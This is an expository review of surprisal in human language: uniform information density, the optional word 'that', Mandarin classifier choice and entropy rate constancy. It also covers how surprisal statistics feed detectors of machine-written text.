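# Surprisal over time in human language, and whether it reveals machine-written text

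## Surprisal, and how evenness and order are measured

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, given the words before it. The idea comes from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, in which less likely events carry more information. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, use surprisal to examine how speakers distribute information over a sentence or a whole conversation. According to one influential hypothesis, speakers spread information as evenly as grammar allows. Other work suggests that surprisal also rises and falls with the structure of a text, perhaps in regular cycles.

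More recently, researchers have used the same measurements to tell human writing from text generated by a language model. This might work if predictable and unpredictable words follow a characteristic pattern in human writing and a different one in machine writing. To interpret any such result, we need to know whether it depends on the order of the surprisal values or only on how widely they spread, and whether people and machines differ in the direction the theory suggests. Both questions require some definitions.

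### From probability to bits

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

s(wₜ) = −log₂ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the word at position t, and the vertical bar means "given". When the logarithm is base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, a word with probability 1/4 has two, and each further halving of the probability adds one more. A word that was certain has a surprisal of zero.

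Take the sentence "The dog chased the cat", with invented probabilities:

| Word | Probability in context | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| dog | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| chased | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| the | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| cat | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The probability of the whole sentence is the product of the five words' probabilities, or 1 in 262,144, and its surprisal is the sum of their surprisals, 18 bits. Surprisals add because they are logarithms of probabilities, so one can treat the information in an utterance as a fixed total and ask how the speaker divided it among the words. Levy and Jaeger start from this sum in *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction*. The mean here is 3.6 bits per word, a little below the average for real language that Juzek (2024) gives in *Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices*, which is 4 to 5 bits depending on the dataset.

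Some papers use the natural logarithm instead, which gives surprisal in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Using nats rescales every value by the same factor, so it doesn't change the pattern, but it affects comparisons between papers because a variance is about 2.08 times as large in squared bits as in squared nats.

The values 3, 6, 5, 1, 3, in that order, form the surprisal contour of the sentence. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025), in *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*, define the contour of a document as the list of surprisals of all its units, from the first, which has no context, to a special symbol that marks the end of the text. The contour is a time series, like a record of daily temperatures, but with one value per word instead of one per day.

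### Whose expectations?

In psychology, surprisal depends on what a reader or listener expects, which nobody can observe directly. The nearest substitute is the cloze task, in which people read the beginning of a text and guess the next word. The share of people who give a word is an estimate of its probability. This works for likely words but not for unlikely ones. If forty people guess and none offers "marzipan", its probability might be one in a hundred or one in a million, a difference of about 13 bits of surprisal. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* that matching a language model's precision would take millions of guesses for each context.

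To calculate surprisal, researchers use a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next item. The model that supplies the probabilities is the measuring model. It is distinct from the generator, the model that wrote a machine-written text, and researchers can apply it to any text, including a novel from 1850. The measuring model is only a proxy for a human mind. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that the choice of proxy needs independent grounds, because one can construct a language model whose surprisals fit nearly any pattern of reading difficulty. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models' surprisals track reading times less well, so a stronger model is not necessarily a better proxy.

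Even with an imperfect proxy for surprisal, Shain's group found that the time people spend reading a word increases roughly linearly with its surprisal. They combined six English reading datasets, with over 2.2 million data points in total.

A model that describes human readers poorly might well suit a detector, which only needs surprisal values that differ between human and machine text. The choice of model still matters for detection, because the same text has a different surprisal contour under a different model.

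The choice of items is a further complication, because language models work with tokens, which are text fragments from a fixed list, rather than words. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to make the list, merges character sequences that often occur together, so frequent words tend to be single tokens and rare words tend to be split into several. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, give the example of "don't", which GPT-2 splits into "don" and "'t", while the convention in a standard linguistic corpus is "do" and "n't". They argue that the scientific question should determine the unit, and that tokenization is only an implementation detail.

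A word's surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. (Punctuation complicates this, because a comma belongs inside "1,000" but marks a boundary in "end, he said".) Suppose a tokenizer cuts "marzipan" into three pieces with surprisals of 9, 4 and 0.1 bits. The word's surprisal is 13.1 bits, which appears as a single high point in a word-level contour. A token-level contour shows a peak followed by a steep drop, because the later pieces are easier to guess once the first is known. Such drops come from spelling and tokenization, not from how a writer paces information. Most detectors work on tokens, so their contours contain many of these drops, and their step-to-step figures are not comparable with word-level figures from psycholinguistics.

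### The argument for an even flow

The uniform information density (UID) hypothesis holds that speakers spread information evenly. In *Redundancy and reduction*, Jaeger (2010) proposes that, within the bounds of grammar and other things being equal, "speakers prefer utterances that distribute information uniformly across the signal". The preference need not be conscious, and speakers have a choice only in the sense that the language offers more than one way to express the message.

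The main argument for it treats speech as a noisy channel. Listeners mishear, get distracted, and have limited time for each word. Shannon showed that any such channel has a capacity, a maximum rate at which it can carry information with as few errors as one likes. Suppose, following an arbitrary figure of Jaeger's, that the capacity is 4 bits per word, and that a speaker has a message of 24 bits. If the speaker uses three words, each must carry 8 bits, twice the capacity, and the listener will lose some of the message. Twelve words at 2 bits each are safe, but that is twice as many words as the message needs. The shortest safe version is six words at 4 bits each.

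If the same six words instead carry 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 and 6 bits, the total is still 24 bits and the average is still 4. But the last three words exceed the capacity, so the listener is likely to miss something, and the first three leave capacity unused that the speaker cannot get back. An efficient speaker with a fixed message therefore stays close to the capacity throughout.

That last step assumes that listeners cannot carry over unused processing capacity from an easy word to a hard one. If they could do so freely, only the average rate would matter, and the uneven version would be just as good. People can presumably do this a little, which would weaken the pressure towards evenness but not remove it. The argument also concerns information per unit of time. A speaker can flatten the peak at a surprising word by slowing down, but a writer cannot. Studies of text usually assume, as a simplification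 that Levy and Jaeger state openly, that every word takes up the same amount of time or space.

Levy and Jaeger offer a second argument for UID, which doesn't depend on the channel. If the effort of understanding a word grows faster than its surprisal, peaks in surprisal take disproportionate effort. Suppose effort is the square of surprisal. Two words with 2 and 8 bits then take 4 + 64 = 68 units of effort, while two words with 5 bits each take 50. If effort is instead proportional to surprisal, both pairs take the same effort, because both total 10 bits, and evenness has no advantage. The straight-line result for reading times therefore counts against this argument. It doesn't refute it, since Shain and colleagues concede that reading data could hardly rule out a slight upward bend, and *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) found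 clearer signs of such a bend in people's judgments of whether sentences are acceptable. Separate evidence on what speakers actually do is mixed.

### Spread and steps

To test any of this one needs a number for evenness, and there is no agreed one. Call the values in a contour s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The mean surprisal is their average:

μ = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The variance score is the average squared distance from that mean:

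V = [(s₁ − μ)² + (s₂ − μ)² + … + (sₙ − μ)²] / n

The step score is the average change from one value to the next. Researchers take it either as an absolute difference or as a squared one:

A = [|s₂ − s₁| + |s₃ − s₂| + … + |sₙ − sₙ₋₁|] / (n − 1)

D = [(s₂ − s₁)² + (s₃ − s₂)² + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁)²] / (n − 1)

For all three scores, lower means more even, and a perfectly flat contour scores zero. "The dog chased the cat" scores V = 3.04, A = 2.5 and D = 7.5. Detection researchers adopted these formulas from psycholinguistics almost unchanged. *GPT-who* (Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee, 2023) uses the mean, the variance score and both step scores as inputs to its detector.

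Meister and colleagues describe the difference as one between global and local variability, and the two can disagree completely. Consider two contours of six values each:

| Contour | Mean | Variance score | Mean absolute step | Mean squared step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 | 5 | 9 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| 2, 8, 2, 8, 2, 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 36 |

Both contours contain the same values, so they have the same mean and variance score. The squared step score is five times higher for the lower contour, because it makes five jumps and the upper one makes only one. Clark, Meister and colleagues (2023) note in *A Cross-Linguistic Pressure for Uniform Information Density in Word Order* that, for a given set of values, the step score is highest when high and low values alternate and lowest when the values are sorted.

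Neither score fully fits the channel argument. A text can do well on the step score while its surprisal climbs slowly from far too little information to far too much. It can do well on variance around its own mean by staying at 8 bits throughout, even if that is far over the channel's capacity. Juzek raises both problems and considers a third measure, the distance from the average surprisal of the language as a whole. Meister and colleagues found that a pull towards a language-wide mean explained their acceptability and reading data best, ahead of a pull towards the mean of the sentence or document. Detectors have mostly used the text's own mean, perhaps only because it is the easiest to compute.

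### What a step score picks up

In real texts, a step score often measures mostly spread, although in the table it behaves as a measure of order. Three lines of algebra show why.

Write dₜ = sₜ − μ for the distance of each value from the mean. The mean cancels out of every step, so the squared step is

(sₜ − sₜ₋₁)² = (dₜ − dₜ₋₁)² = dₜ² + dₜ₋₁² − 2dₜdₜ₋₁

Now average over the text. The first two terms each average to about V. The product dₜdₜ₋₁ is positive when neighbours lie on the same side of the mean and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Its average, divided by V, is the lag-one autocorrelation ρ₁, the correlation of the contour with a copy of itself shifted by one place. Hence

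D ≈ 2V(1 − ρ₁)

Roberts and Are (2017) prove in *An early warning system for multivariate time series* that the formula holds exactly in the limit for a long series whose mean, variance and autocorrelation do not drift. In short series it is approximate, because the first and last values enter only one step each, but it happens to be exact for the two toy contours. Averaged over the five neighbouring pairs, ρ₁ is 0.6 for 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 and −1 for the alternating contour, so the formula gives 18 × 0.4 = 7.2 and 18 × 2 = 36.

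If neighbouring surprisals are uncorrelated, ρ₁ is zero and the squared step score is twice the variance score. When ρ₁ is between −0.1 and 0.1, the squared step score is between 1.8 and 2.2 times the variance. If human texts had a variance of 12 and machine texts a variance of 8, with no correlation between neighbours in either, their squared step scores would be about 24 and 16. A detector could separate the two groups by these scores, and its designers might conclude that people and machines differ in how surprisal moves from token to token, when only the spread differs. The absolute step score has the same weakness, because doubling every surprisal's distance from the mean without changing the order also doubles every step.

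One remedy is to divide D by V, which gives a ratio of about 2(1 − ρ₁) that depends only on order. A ratio near 2 means that neighbouring values are uncorrelated, a lower one that the contour moves smoothly, and a higher one that it zigzags. Roberts and Are use the square root of this ratio to look for approaching instability in noisy systems, and medicine is one of their intended applications.

### The shuffle test

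A more general remedy is to shuffle the contour's values many times and recompute the measure after each shuffle. This works for any measure, including ones too complicated for algebra. The mean and the variance score stay the same, but a measure that depends on order will change. If the original result lies outside the range of nearly all the results from the shuffled contours, the order in the text is more than chance.

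For the six values above, the squared step score averages 21.6 over all possible orders. In general, the average is 2V × n/(n − 1), slightly more than twice the variance. The contour 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 scores well below this, at 7.2, and the alternating contour scores well above it, at 36. But with only six values, neither result means much. Three 2s and three 8s can be arranged in only twenty distinct ways, and two of these are as smooth as the first contour, so one shuffle in ten would match it by chance. A text of several hundred tokens gives a much more sensitive test.

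Shuffling applies to the surprisal values, not the words, because scrambled words would give the measuring model nonsense for context and change every surprisal.

The same procedure can check whether a detector relies on the order of surprisal values. One shuffles the values within every human and machine text, retrains the detector on the shuffled contours and compares its accuracy with the original. If accuracy falls, order contributed something; otherwise, the detector did not need it. The test cannot identify which kind of order mattered, because shuffling destroys links between neighbouring values, slow drifts over the document and regular cycles all at once. Separating these requires looking at autocorrelation over longer lags, or at the spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency in the contour.

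### Three claims about evenness

Writers on this subject use "even" and "uniform" for claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

UID, as Jaeger states it, predicts that speakers choosing between ways of saying the same thing will, other things being equal, tend to pick the one with the flatter contour. Someone giving instructions might choose between "next move the triangle over there" and "next take the triangle and move it over there". Suppose one version of a 12-bit message carries 2 and then 10 bits, and a longer version carries 2, 4 and 6. A speaker who picks the longer version has behaved as UID predicts, even though its contour is not flat. Jaeger says explicitly that the hypothesis does not require every word to carry the same amount of information. Testing it requires the version the speaker passed over, or a reasonable reconstruction. Clark and colleagues, for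 instance, took sentences from ten languages, rearranged the words according to invented grammars, and tested whether information was spread more evenly in the real order than in the rearranged ones.

A low variance score describes one finished text and doesn't compare it with other ways the writer could have phrased it. The score depends on topic and genre as well as on the writer's choices, so a weather bulletin produced from a template may score lower than a poem whose author weighed every word. Higher variance scores in human texts than in machine texts would not refute UID, because the machine's text was never one of the human writer's options. For the same reason, UID doesn't firmly predict that human texts should score lower. That prediction also assumes that the machine text is a fair sample of what a writer without a preference for evenness would have produced.

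In a regular cycle, surprisal rises and falls with a fixed period, the number of tokens after which the pattern repeats. The contour 4, 6, 4, 6, 4, 6 has a perfect cycle with a period of two, but a variance score of only 1. A jumble of 2s and 8s has a variance score of 9 and may have no cycle. Cycles depend entirely on the order of the values, so shuffling destroys them. Tsipidi and colleagues, who look for such cycles, point out that they would be compatible both with adjacent tokens having similar values and with values tending to cluster around the mean.

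### Scoring a detector

Papers on detection report standard measures such as F1, AUROC and the false positive rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, and recall, the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, so it is high only when both are high. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect separation. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags as machine-written.

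AUROC can show the direction of a difference, which F1 can hide. If a detector treats low variance as the sign of a machine and its AUROC is 0.2, variance separates the two groups quite well, but the machine texts tend to have the higher variance. A trained classifier learns the direction from its examples, so a high F1 shows that human and machine texts differ, but not which are more even. The false positive rate matters most to the people whose writing is checked. At a rate of 1 per cent, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays will wrongly accuse 100 students. A good AUROC does not guarantee a rate that low, because it averages over every possible threshold and a school has to pick one.

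## The optional word "that": do speakers even out information within a sentence?

English speakers can say "My boss confirmed that we were crazy" or "My boss confirmed we were crazy", and the two mean nearly the same thing. This makes "that" a convenient test of UID, because the researcher knows what else the speaker could have said. The choice arises in complement clauses, which complete a verb such as "confirm" or "think", and in many relative clauses, which describe a noun, as in "the family (that) you cook for". UID predicts that speakers will say "that" more often when the clause is unexpected.

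### How one word splits a peak

When a speaker leaves out "that", the first word of the clause carries two pieces of information at once: that a clause has begun, and what its first word is. Levy and Jaeger write its surprisal as a sum:

−log₂ p(first word | context) = −log₂ p(clause | context) − log₂ p(first word | clause, context)

Saying "that" puts the surprisal of starting a clause on a separate word, before the clause's own first word. Suppose a clause follows "My boss confirmed" one time in 16 and "My boss thinks" one time in two, and one clause in eight begins with "we".

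| Wording | Surprisal of "that" | Surprisal of "we" |
|---|---|---|
| My boss confirmed we … | (absent) | 7 bits |
| My boss confirmed that we … | 4 bits | 3 bits |
| My boss thinks we … | (absent) | 4 bits |
| My boss thinks that we … | 1 bit | 3 bits |

If the listener can take in about 4 bits per word, the bare clause after "confirmed" overloads one word, and "that" brings both words within the limit. After "thinks" the bare clause already fits, so "that" would add a nearly empty word. (The sums ignore the chance that "that" is a pronoun, as in "My boss confirmed that", and the uncertainty over whether the speaker will say it at all. Both would change the figures a little, but not the contrast between the verbs.)

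### Relative clauses

Levy and Jaeger took 3,452 relative clauses from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations in American English. They estimated the surprisal of each clause's opening word from the two words before the clause. Where speakers usually say "that", any other word is rare in that position and will look surprising for that reason alone, so they deleted every optional "that" from the corpus before making the estimates. Even with this correction, speakers said "that" more often where the next word would have been more surprising without it.

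This pattern could be a side effect of something else, such as speakers using "that" more often in longer clauses. In a second test, Levy and Jaeger estimated how likely a relative clause was at each point, given the words and grammatical structure so far. They entered this estimate into a logistic regression, a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, with controls for clause length, distance from the noun, speech rate, hesitation and other influences. Predictability still improved the model's fit (χ² = 54.3), by an amount that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Estimates from the last few words and estimates from grammatical structure contributed separately, which suggests that speakers track more than the words they have just said.

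### Complement clauses

Jaeger studied complement clauses in a part of Switchboard that linguists had parsed and checked by hand, about 800,000 words from 642 conversations. After exclusions, he had 6,716 clauses from 346 speakers, who said "that" in only 17.5 per cent of them. The verbs "think" and "guess" introduced two thirds of the clauses, and speakers rarely said "that" after either.

He used a simple measure of information, the negative logarithm of how often each verb takes a complement clause. "Guess" takes one in 62.3 per cent of its uses, so the clause carries about 0.7 bits, while "worry" takes one in 3.2 per cent, so the clause carries about 5 bits. Speakers said "that" in 1 per cent of the clauses after "guess" and in 75 per cent of those after "worry".

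Jaeger then fitted a multilevel logit model, a logistic regression that also allows for differences between groups of observations, in this case between speakers. In outline:

ln[p(that) / p(no that)] = controls + β × information + speaker's own tendency

The model included 25 control parameters, which covered pauses, hesitations and speech rate, the length of the clause, the frequency of the verb, the kind of subject in each clause, possible ambiguity, and whether the previous complement clause in the conversation had contained "that". With all of these in the model, the coefficient for information was β = 0.47 (p < 0.0001). If the unit is one bit, as on the axis of Jaeger's plot, each extra bit multiplies the odds of "that" by about 1.6. Information improved the fit more (χ² = 263) than the four fluency parameters combined (194) or the three parameters for length and distance combined (168).

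This effect is strong, but it explains only part of the difference between verbs. The 4.3-bit difference between "guess" and "worry" should raise the odds of "that" by a factor of about 7.5, but the observed odds differ by a factor of roughly 300.

### Do verbs simply have habits?

Since Jaeger's measure has one value per verb, it may pick up anything else that distinguishes verbs. For example, "I guess" often works as a hedge, like "maybe", and perhaps speakers have learned it as a fixed phrase without "that". The effect remained when Jaeger removed such hedges, which left 3,033 clauses. It also remained when he instead let each verb have its own baseline rate of "that", but it was much weaker, with χ² falling from 263 to 7.1 (p < 0.008). Most of the original statistical strength therefore came from differences between verbs that information might or might not explain.

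Hao and Kaiser (2025), in *Uniform Information Density and Syntactic Reduction*, repeated the test on a much larger scale, using 51,276 complement clauses across 50 verbs from transcripts of 1,656 video conversations between strangers. Jaeger's verb-based measure again predicted "that", with a coefficient of 0.28. But once each verb had its own baseline, the coefficient fell to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.18).

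Hao and Kaiser also tried a measure that varies with context. They took the language model GPT-2's internal representation of each verb, which reflects the words before it, and trained a small neural network to predict from this whether a complement clause would follow. The prediction for "know" can therefore differ between "I know" and "do you know". The measure had a coefficient of 0.12 and remained significant with the verb baselines included (p < 0.001). They standardised their predictors, so 0.12 means that one standard deviation more information raises the odds of "that" by about 13 per cent, which is a modest effect.

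Hao and Kaiser suggest that Jaeger's smaller dataset may have exaggerated the verb-based effect. But their own null result is not evidence that the effect is absent. The coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12 are nearly the same size, and the verb-based one is less certain because it rests on comparisons among only 50 verbs. A more serious worry is that GPT-2's representation may capture phrases as well as expectations. Hao and Kaiser control for the verb and the subject separately, but the phrase "I guess" can have an effect that the separate effects of "I" and "guess" don't account for.

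The test also assumes that a sentence means the same thing with or without "that". In *Complementizers and Epistemic Authority*, Tollan and Palaz propose instead that the choice is related to epistemic authority, roughly who is in a position to know. Hao and Kaiser's data are compatible with this kind of explanation, since speakers said "that" more often when the subject of the main verb was "you" than when it was "I", even when the model included information as a factor. Insofar as "that" changes the meaning, a speaker who adds it is choosing what information to convey as well as how to spread it out.

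### The same pattern elsewhere

Other kinds of choice show a similar pattern. Aylett and Turk (2004) found that speakers pronounce predictable syllables more briefly. Mahowald and colleagues (2013) found that people prefer short forms such as "math" to long ones such as "mathematics" when the context makes the word predictable. Clark and colleagues' comparison of real and rearranged word orders in ten languages also supported UID, although it concerns the grammars of languages more than the choices of individual speakers.

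Hao and Kaiser cite an exception to UID's prediction that speakers spend less time on more probable sounds. Kuperman and colleagues (2007) found that Dutch speakers pronounce the linking sounds inside compound words for longer when those sounds are more probable.

### Saying whatever is ready

Even where the pattern holds, it could have a cause other than a preference for evenness. Ferreira and Dell (2000) proposed that speakers begin with whatever words are ready, an idea known as availability-based production. After "My boss confirmed", a speaker who has "we" ready says it at once. If the next word isn't ready, the speaker can fill the time with "that", which is common and easy to retrieve, and this helps the speaker plan whether or not it helps the listener.

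Jaeger's data contain clear signs of this. A pause at the start of the clause about tripled the odds of "that", and slower speech and hesitations also went with more "that". He controlled for all of these, and surprisal still predicted "that". But pauses and hesitations reveal only the planning difficulty that listeners can hear. If unexpected clauses take slightly longer to plan without audible signs, availability predicts the same link between surprisal and "that" as UID does, and a regression cannot fully separate the two explanations.

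Some evidence suggests that availability alone does not explain speakers' choices. Earlier work by Jaeger found no sign that saying "that" made the following speech more fluent, though one might expect it to if the word gave speakers useful time. After controlling for the availability of the following words, Frank and Jaeger (2008) found that speakers prefer "he is" to "he's" when the verb carries more information, and a delay in finding the next word would not explain this preference.

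### Mandarin classifiers

A sharper test needs a choice about which the two accounts make opposite predictions. Zhan and Levy (2018), in *Comparing Theories of Speaker Choice Using a Model of Classifier Production*, found such a choice in Mandarin. Mandarin requires a classifier between a number and a noun, which is a word that fits the kind of thing counted. "Three tables" can be *san zhang zhuozi*, where *zhang* is for flat things, or *san ge zhuozi*, where *ge* is a general classifier that goes with almost any noun.

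The specific classifier is less predictable than *ge*, but it narrows down the noun. With invented figures, *ge* might carry 1 bit and "table" 9 bits after it, while *zhang* and "table" might carry 5 bits each. UID therefore predicts that speakers use specific classifiers more often before unexpected nouns, to reduce the peak in surprisal at the noun. The availability account predicts that they use them less often there, because a speaker has to have the noun in mind, or at least know that the thing is flat, before choosing *zhang*. If unexpected nouns come to mind more slowly, *ge* will more often be the only classifier ready in time.

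Zhan and Levy extracted nearly 1.5 million pairs of classifiers and nouns from online Chinese news and analysed two samples, each drawn from about a tenth of the noun types. They replaced every classifier with the same symbol before computing the surprisal of the nouns, so that the choice of classifier could not help the model predict the noun. In both samples, writers used specific classifiers less often before more surprising nouns, which favours the availability account. Each extra bit of surprisal lowered the odds of a specific classifier by roughly 4 per cent in one sample and 6 per cent in the other (coefficients of −0.038 and −0.059).

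News text is an odd place to find this effect, because a journalist has time to think of the right classifier and an editor can correct it. Zhan and Levy acknowledge that speech would have been better, but no spoken corpus was large enough, so they ran an experiment in which people named pictures aloud. *Availability-Based Production Predicts Speakers’ Real-time Choices of Mandarin Classifiers* reports that speakers used *ge* more often for things with less common names, and more often under time pressure. The effect of time pressure is especially good evidence for availability, which predicts it directly, whereas UID has no obvious reason to. However, the experiment varied how common a noun was, not how predictable it was in a sentence. Zhan and Levy also note that naming pictures may not be very communicative, so speakers may have had little reason to help a listener.

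A conference abstract, *Speaker-oriented versus listener-oriented production* (2026), reports a test on speech from 2,841 YouTube videos by Taiwanese and Chinese creators. Speakers again chose general classifiers more often before nouns that were surprising in context, as the availability account predicts. But they chose specific classifiers more often before nouns that were rare overall, and the abstract's interpretation is that this helps the listener. It also reports that the availability effect was weaker for Taiwanese speakers than for Chinese speakers.

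The result for rare nouns seems to conflict with the picture-naming experiment, in which speakers used the general classifier more with less common nouns. It may also come partly from how the study measured specificity. Each classifier's score depended on how much more often it occurred with its nouns than chance would predict, and that statistic tends to be higher for rare words. A classifier used with rare nouns could therefore count as specific only because those nouns are rare. The finding on surprisal in context is better supported, since it agrees with Zhan and Levy's corpus study.

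These results count against UID as the main influence on classifier choice, but they don't rule out a weaker preference for evenness, because a regression shows only the net effect. If availability favoured *ge* and evenness weakly favoured *zhang*, the data would look much as they do. The same problem weakens the evidence from "that", where availability and evenness favour the same choice, so some of the effect that Jaeger attributed to evenness may be due to availability.

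### From a choice of words to a finished text

The best-supported conclusion is that people tend to use more words, or longer ones, where the message would otherwise be hard to predict. This tendency influences how they choose between wordings of the same message, but it competes with planning, meaning and habit. In *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story*, Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues (2024) say that most of the support for UID is for a soft pressure of this kind. They also criticize the hypothesis for not specifying which patterns of surprisal count as uniform, or over what stretch of text.

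The studies of "that" do not settle this, because they didn't need to measure a whole surprisal contour. Jaeger's test relates one number, the information at the start of a clause, to whether the speaker says "that". It doesn't use a variance score, a step score, or the order of surprisal values across the conversation.

The choice of "that" would also have little effect on a variance score. In Jaeger's corpus, speakers could choose whether to begin a complement clause with "that" about once every 110 words. In a passage of that length with a mean surprisal of 4.5 bits and a variance score of 12, replacing a "we" of 7 bits with a "that" of 4 and a "we" of 3 would lower the variance score by about 1 per cent. Speakers make many other choices, and these could add up, but names, numbers, changes of subject and grammar cause peaks and troughs in surprisal that no choice of wording will remove.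 A writer who always chose the wording that made surprisal more even could still produce a text with a high variance score.

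## Whole documents: does the rate of information stay constant?

The channel argument also applies to whole documents. A writer who stays close to the reader's capacity should deliver information at the same rate in the twentieth sentence as in the first. In *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, Genzel and Charniak (2002) proposed that writers do this and called the idea the entropy rate constancy principle.

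Entropy is expected surprisal, the average surprisal of every possible next word, weighted by each word's probability. Researchers estimate it by averaging the surprisals of the words that actually came next, over many documents. The principle therefore concerns the trend in average surprisal from the start of a document to its end, not how widely surprisal varies around that average.

### Why later sentences should be harder out of context

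Genzel and Charniak divide the text before a word into two parts. C is all the earlier sentences, and L is the part of the current sentence that precedes the word. For a word X,

H(X | C, L) = H(X | L) − I(X; C | L)

The left side is the entropy of the word for someone who has read the whole text so far. H(X | L) is its entropy for someone who has read only the current sentence up to that point. The last term, the mutual information, is how much the earlier sentences reduce the uncertainty. For example, many things could follow "He denied", but "the charges" is an easy guess in an article about a fraud trial.

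In the first sentence of an article, C is empty and the last term is zero. As the article continues, C grows, so the last term should grow too. If the left side stays constant, H(X | L) must rise by the same amount. Later sentences should therefore be harder to predict than early ones when a model scores each sentence on its own.

Genzel and Charniak could test only this indirect prediction, because no model in 2002 could make good enough use of everything earlier in the article to measure the left side. A model of single sentences is enough to measure H(X | L).

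### The rise in newspaper text

The study used *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text annotated with grammatical structure. It averaged the estimated information per word across all first sentences, all second sentences and so on. With an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, the averages rose with sentence number, most clearly near the start. A statistical parser, which also uses grammatical structure, gave lower estimates with the same upward trend.

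A third method used a larger sample, 23 million words of the newspaper from 1987. It measured how many words from the start of each sentence also occurred as a sequence in a separate sample of 3 million words, since longer matches mean more predictable text. The estimates again rose, except for a sharp dip at the second sentence. Genzel and Charniak attributed the dip to the newspaper's stock phrasing, because 1.5 per cent of second sentences began with "the terms were not disclosed".

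The rise also appeared for determiners (words such as "the") and prepositions, which are small, fixed sets of words that writers use throughout a document, so it can't come only from rarer words in later sentences. Those sentences must also use common words in less predictable ways.

*The Entropy Rate Principle as a Predictor of Processing Effort* (Keller, 2004) summarises a follow-up study, Genzel and Charniak's *Variation of Entropy and Parse Trees of Sentences* (2003). The follow-up found that sentence-only entropy rises in several genres, though by different amounts, and that it also rises within paragraphs. Constancy could explain the rise within paragraphs. A new paragraph often changes the subject, so the earlier text helps less in predicting its first sentence, and that sentence has to be easier to predict on its own if the rate is to stay constant. Since the rise over a whole article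 is small, a rise within each paragraph also suggests that sentence-only entropy drops back when a new paragraph starts.

### A small effect

Keller repeated the n-gram measurement on the same articles. Over the first 25 sentence positions, the average entropy at each position had a correlation of 0.64 with sentence number. But averaging hid nearly all the differences between individual sentences. Without averaging, the correlation was only 0.06, so position accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in entropy.

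He also found that longer sentences tended to come earlier in the articles, and that sentence length alone predicted position about as well as entropy did. After he removed the influence of length, the correlation between entropy and position for individual sentences was 0.08, so entropy still rose through the articles, but only weakly.

In *Evidence for Efficient Language Production in Chinese*, Qian and Jaeger (2009) estimated the size of the rise in bits. With sentence length controlled, each sentence in the *Wall Street Journal* articles carried 0.29 bits more than the one before, or about 0.01 bits more per word. At that rate, average surprisal would start at nearly 8 bits per word and rise by less than 0.3 over 25 sentences, but the rise slowed as the articles went on. Their results for Mandarin news were less clear. They found no significant rise in their main test, on 320 sentences,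 but did find one in the 6,240 sentences they had used to train the model. They concluded only tentatively that the principle holds in Chinese.

Keller also tried to test the left side of the equation with human readers instead of a model of context. If information in context is constant, people should spend as long per word on late sentences as on early ones. He used eye-tracking records of 23 people reading ten newspaper articles, and controlled for word length and frequency. Reading time had a correlation of 0.16 with sentence entropy but essentially none with sentence position (−0.03, p = 0.56).

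This is weaker support for constancy than it looks, because sentence-only entropy fell with position in these ten articles instead of rising. If context also helped more as the articles went on, the entropy in context should have fallen too, and people should have sped up. Such a change could easily have gone undetected in only 125 sentences.

### Direct tests with neural models

The indirect test also has a logical gap, which Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023) point out in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*. If the rate is constant, sentence-only entropy must rise, but it can also rise when the rate is not constant, because the help from context may grow faster or slower than that entropy. The invented figures below, in bits per word, show the same rise with a constant rate and with a falling one.

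| Sentence | Entropy without context | Help from context (slow growth) | Entropy in context | Help from context (fast growth) | Entropy in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 5th | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 20th | 7.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Neural language models can use hundreds of words of earlier text, so they can estimate entropy in context directly. Verma and colleagues did this with three news collections: *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, web news that appeared after GPT-2's training, and articles from the Arabic newspaper *Al-Ittihad*. They compared a trigram model, which uses only the two preceding words, with versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned (trained further) on each collection. They then averaged surprisal across documents at each position in the first 500 tokens.

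With the trigram model, average surprisal rose in all three collections, as in 2002. With GPT-2, it fell steeply over the opening words. It then kept falling in the *New York Times*, but more and more slowly. In the web news it rose sharply and then stayed roughly constant, and in the Arabic articles it rose slowly before starting to fall again. All four sizes of GPT-2 showed the decline in the *New York Times*, and a smaller run with GPT-3 gave similar results.

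Some of the steep fall at the start is probably because the measuring model has less context than a human reader. Someone who opens a newspaper already knows that the text will be news, in a certain style, and has usually read the headline, but a language model has only the text it receives. When Verma and colleagues supplied the headline, the first words of the web articles became much easier to predict, but after 100 words the headline made little difference.

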